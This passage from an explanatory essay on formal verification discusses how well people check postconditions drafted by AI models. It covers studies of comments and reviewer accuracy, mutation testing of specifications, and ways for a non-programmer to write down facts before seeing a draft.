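In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, some postconditions came with an English comment. Comments didn't improve accuracy overall, even when they matched the postcondition exactly, and an exact comment added about 20 seconds to each judgement. When a comment left out one of the postcondition's requirements, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% without any comment, but they were more confident. The researchers describe the comparison with no comment as anecdotal, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Siu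 and colleagues presented some specifications as indented English text, and this made no significant difference either.

Both experiments tested explanations that accompanied or restated a formula. A shop owner who reads "the customer's balance falls by the stored amount in euros" has an easier task: comparing that sentence with what the shop does. A faithful translation might help the owner, even though comments didn't help programmers check logic.

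A model can also select which specifications a person should read. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) compared models' verdicts with those of three human annotators and concluded that models can flag specifications that probably contain errors, but aren't reliable enough to make the final decision. Flagging would save reading time only if the model didn't flag too many correct specifications.

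### Changing the program to test the specification

A tool can look for gaps in a specification by making small changes to the program, a technique called mutation. Take the absolute-value method whose postcondition is only that the result is never negative:

1. The verifier confirms that the original method satisfies the postcondition.
2. The tool changes the method, for instance so that it returns 0 for every input.
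3. The verifier checks the changed method against the same postcondition.
4. If the changed method passes, the specification allows its behaviour too, and the tool can ask the user whether returning 0 for −5 would be acceptable.

The user answers a question about one number and doesn't have to notice a missing clause. Noticing missing clauses seems a good job for a tool, since programmers' ratings of completeness were so weakly related to the bugs a postcondition could detect. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites MutDafny, by Amaral, Mendes and Campos, which uses mutation to assess Dafny specifications.

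A tool can also change the specification. In the same example, it could try a stricter postcondition that requires the result to be either x or −x. The original code still passes, so the old postcondition allowed results that the code never produces. The user can then decide whether they meant to allow those results.

Mutation can't find a specification that is strict but wrong. For example, a postcondition might require the customer's balance to fall by `order.amount` euros when the amount is in cents. If a tool changes the program to divide the amount by 100, the verifier rejects the changed program, and the tool counts this in the specification's favour even though the change was correct.

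### Is approving a draft as good as writing one?

A model's draft saves the user from writing formal logic, which people do badly. Greenman and colleagues found that each group made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them. But the reading task was only to explain a formula, and the other two experiments suggest that finding mistakes is much harder.

If a user writes the specification and mistakenly makes it too strict, the proof will usually fail and reveal the error, as happened with BesFS. If the generator drafts the specification and the user overlooks a misreading in it, the code probably contains the same misreading, so the proof can succeed. Forgetting an "always" weakens the specification, so that error can go unnoticed in either case, though mutation testing may find it.

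It is unclear how much a draft influences its reviewer. Kaufman and Murali suggest that programmers may be inclined to accept AI-written specifications, or that showing a statement to be wrong may take more effort than confirming it. Siu and colleagues found a similar tendency to approve in an experiment that wasn't about AI-written drafts, so AI authorship can't be the whole explanation. The tendency isn't universal. For one of Kaufman and Murali's functions, 82% of programmers recognised the incorrect postcondition as incorrect, but only 18% recognised the correct one as correct. Neither experiment compared people who reviewed a draft with people who wrote their own.

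The user can avoid some of this influence by writing down a few facts in ordinary language before seeing any draft. The shop owner could write "order amounts are in cents" and "an order stored as 1,250 costs the customer 12.50 euros". The model would turn these into a specification, and the 1,250 example would then serve as a test of it. This takes a few minutes and no knowledge of logic, but it covers only the facts that the owner thinks to write down.
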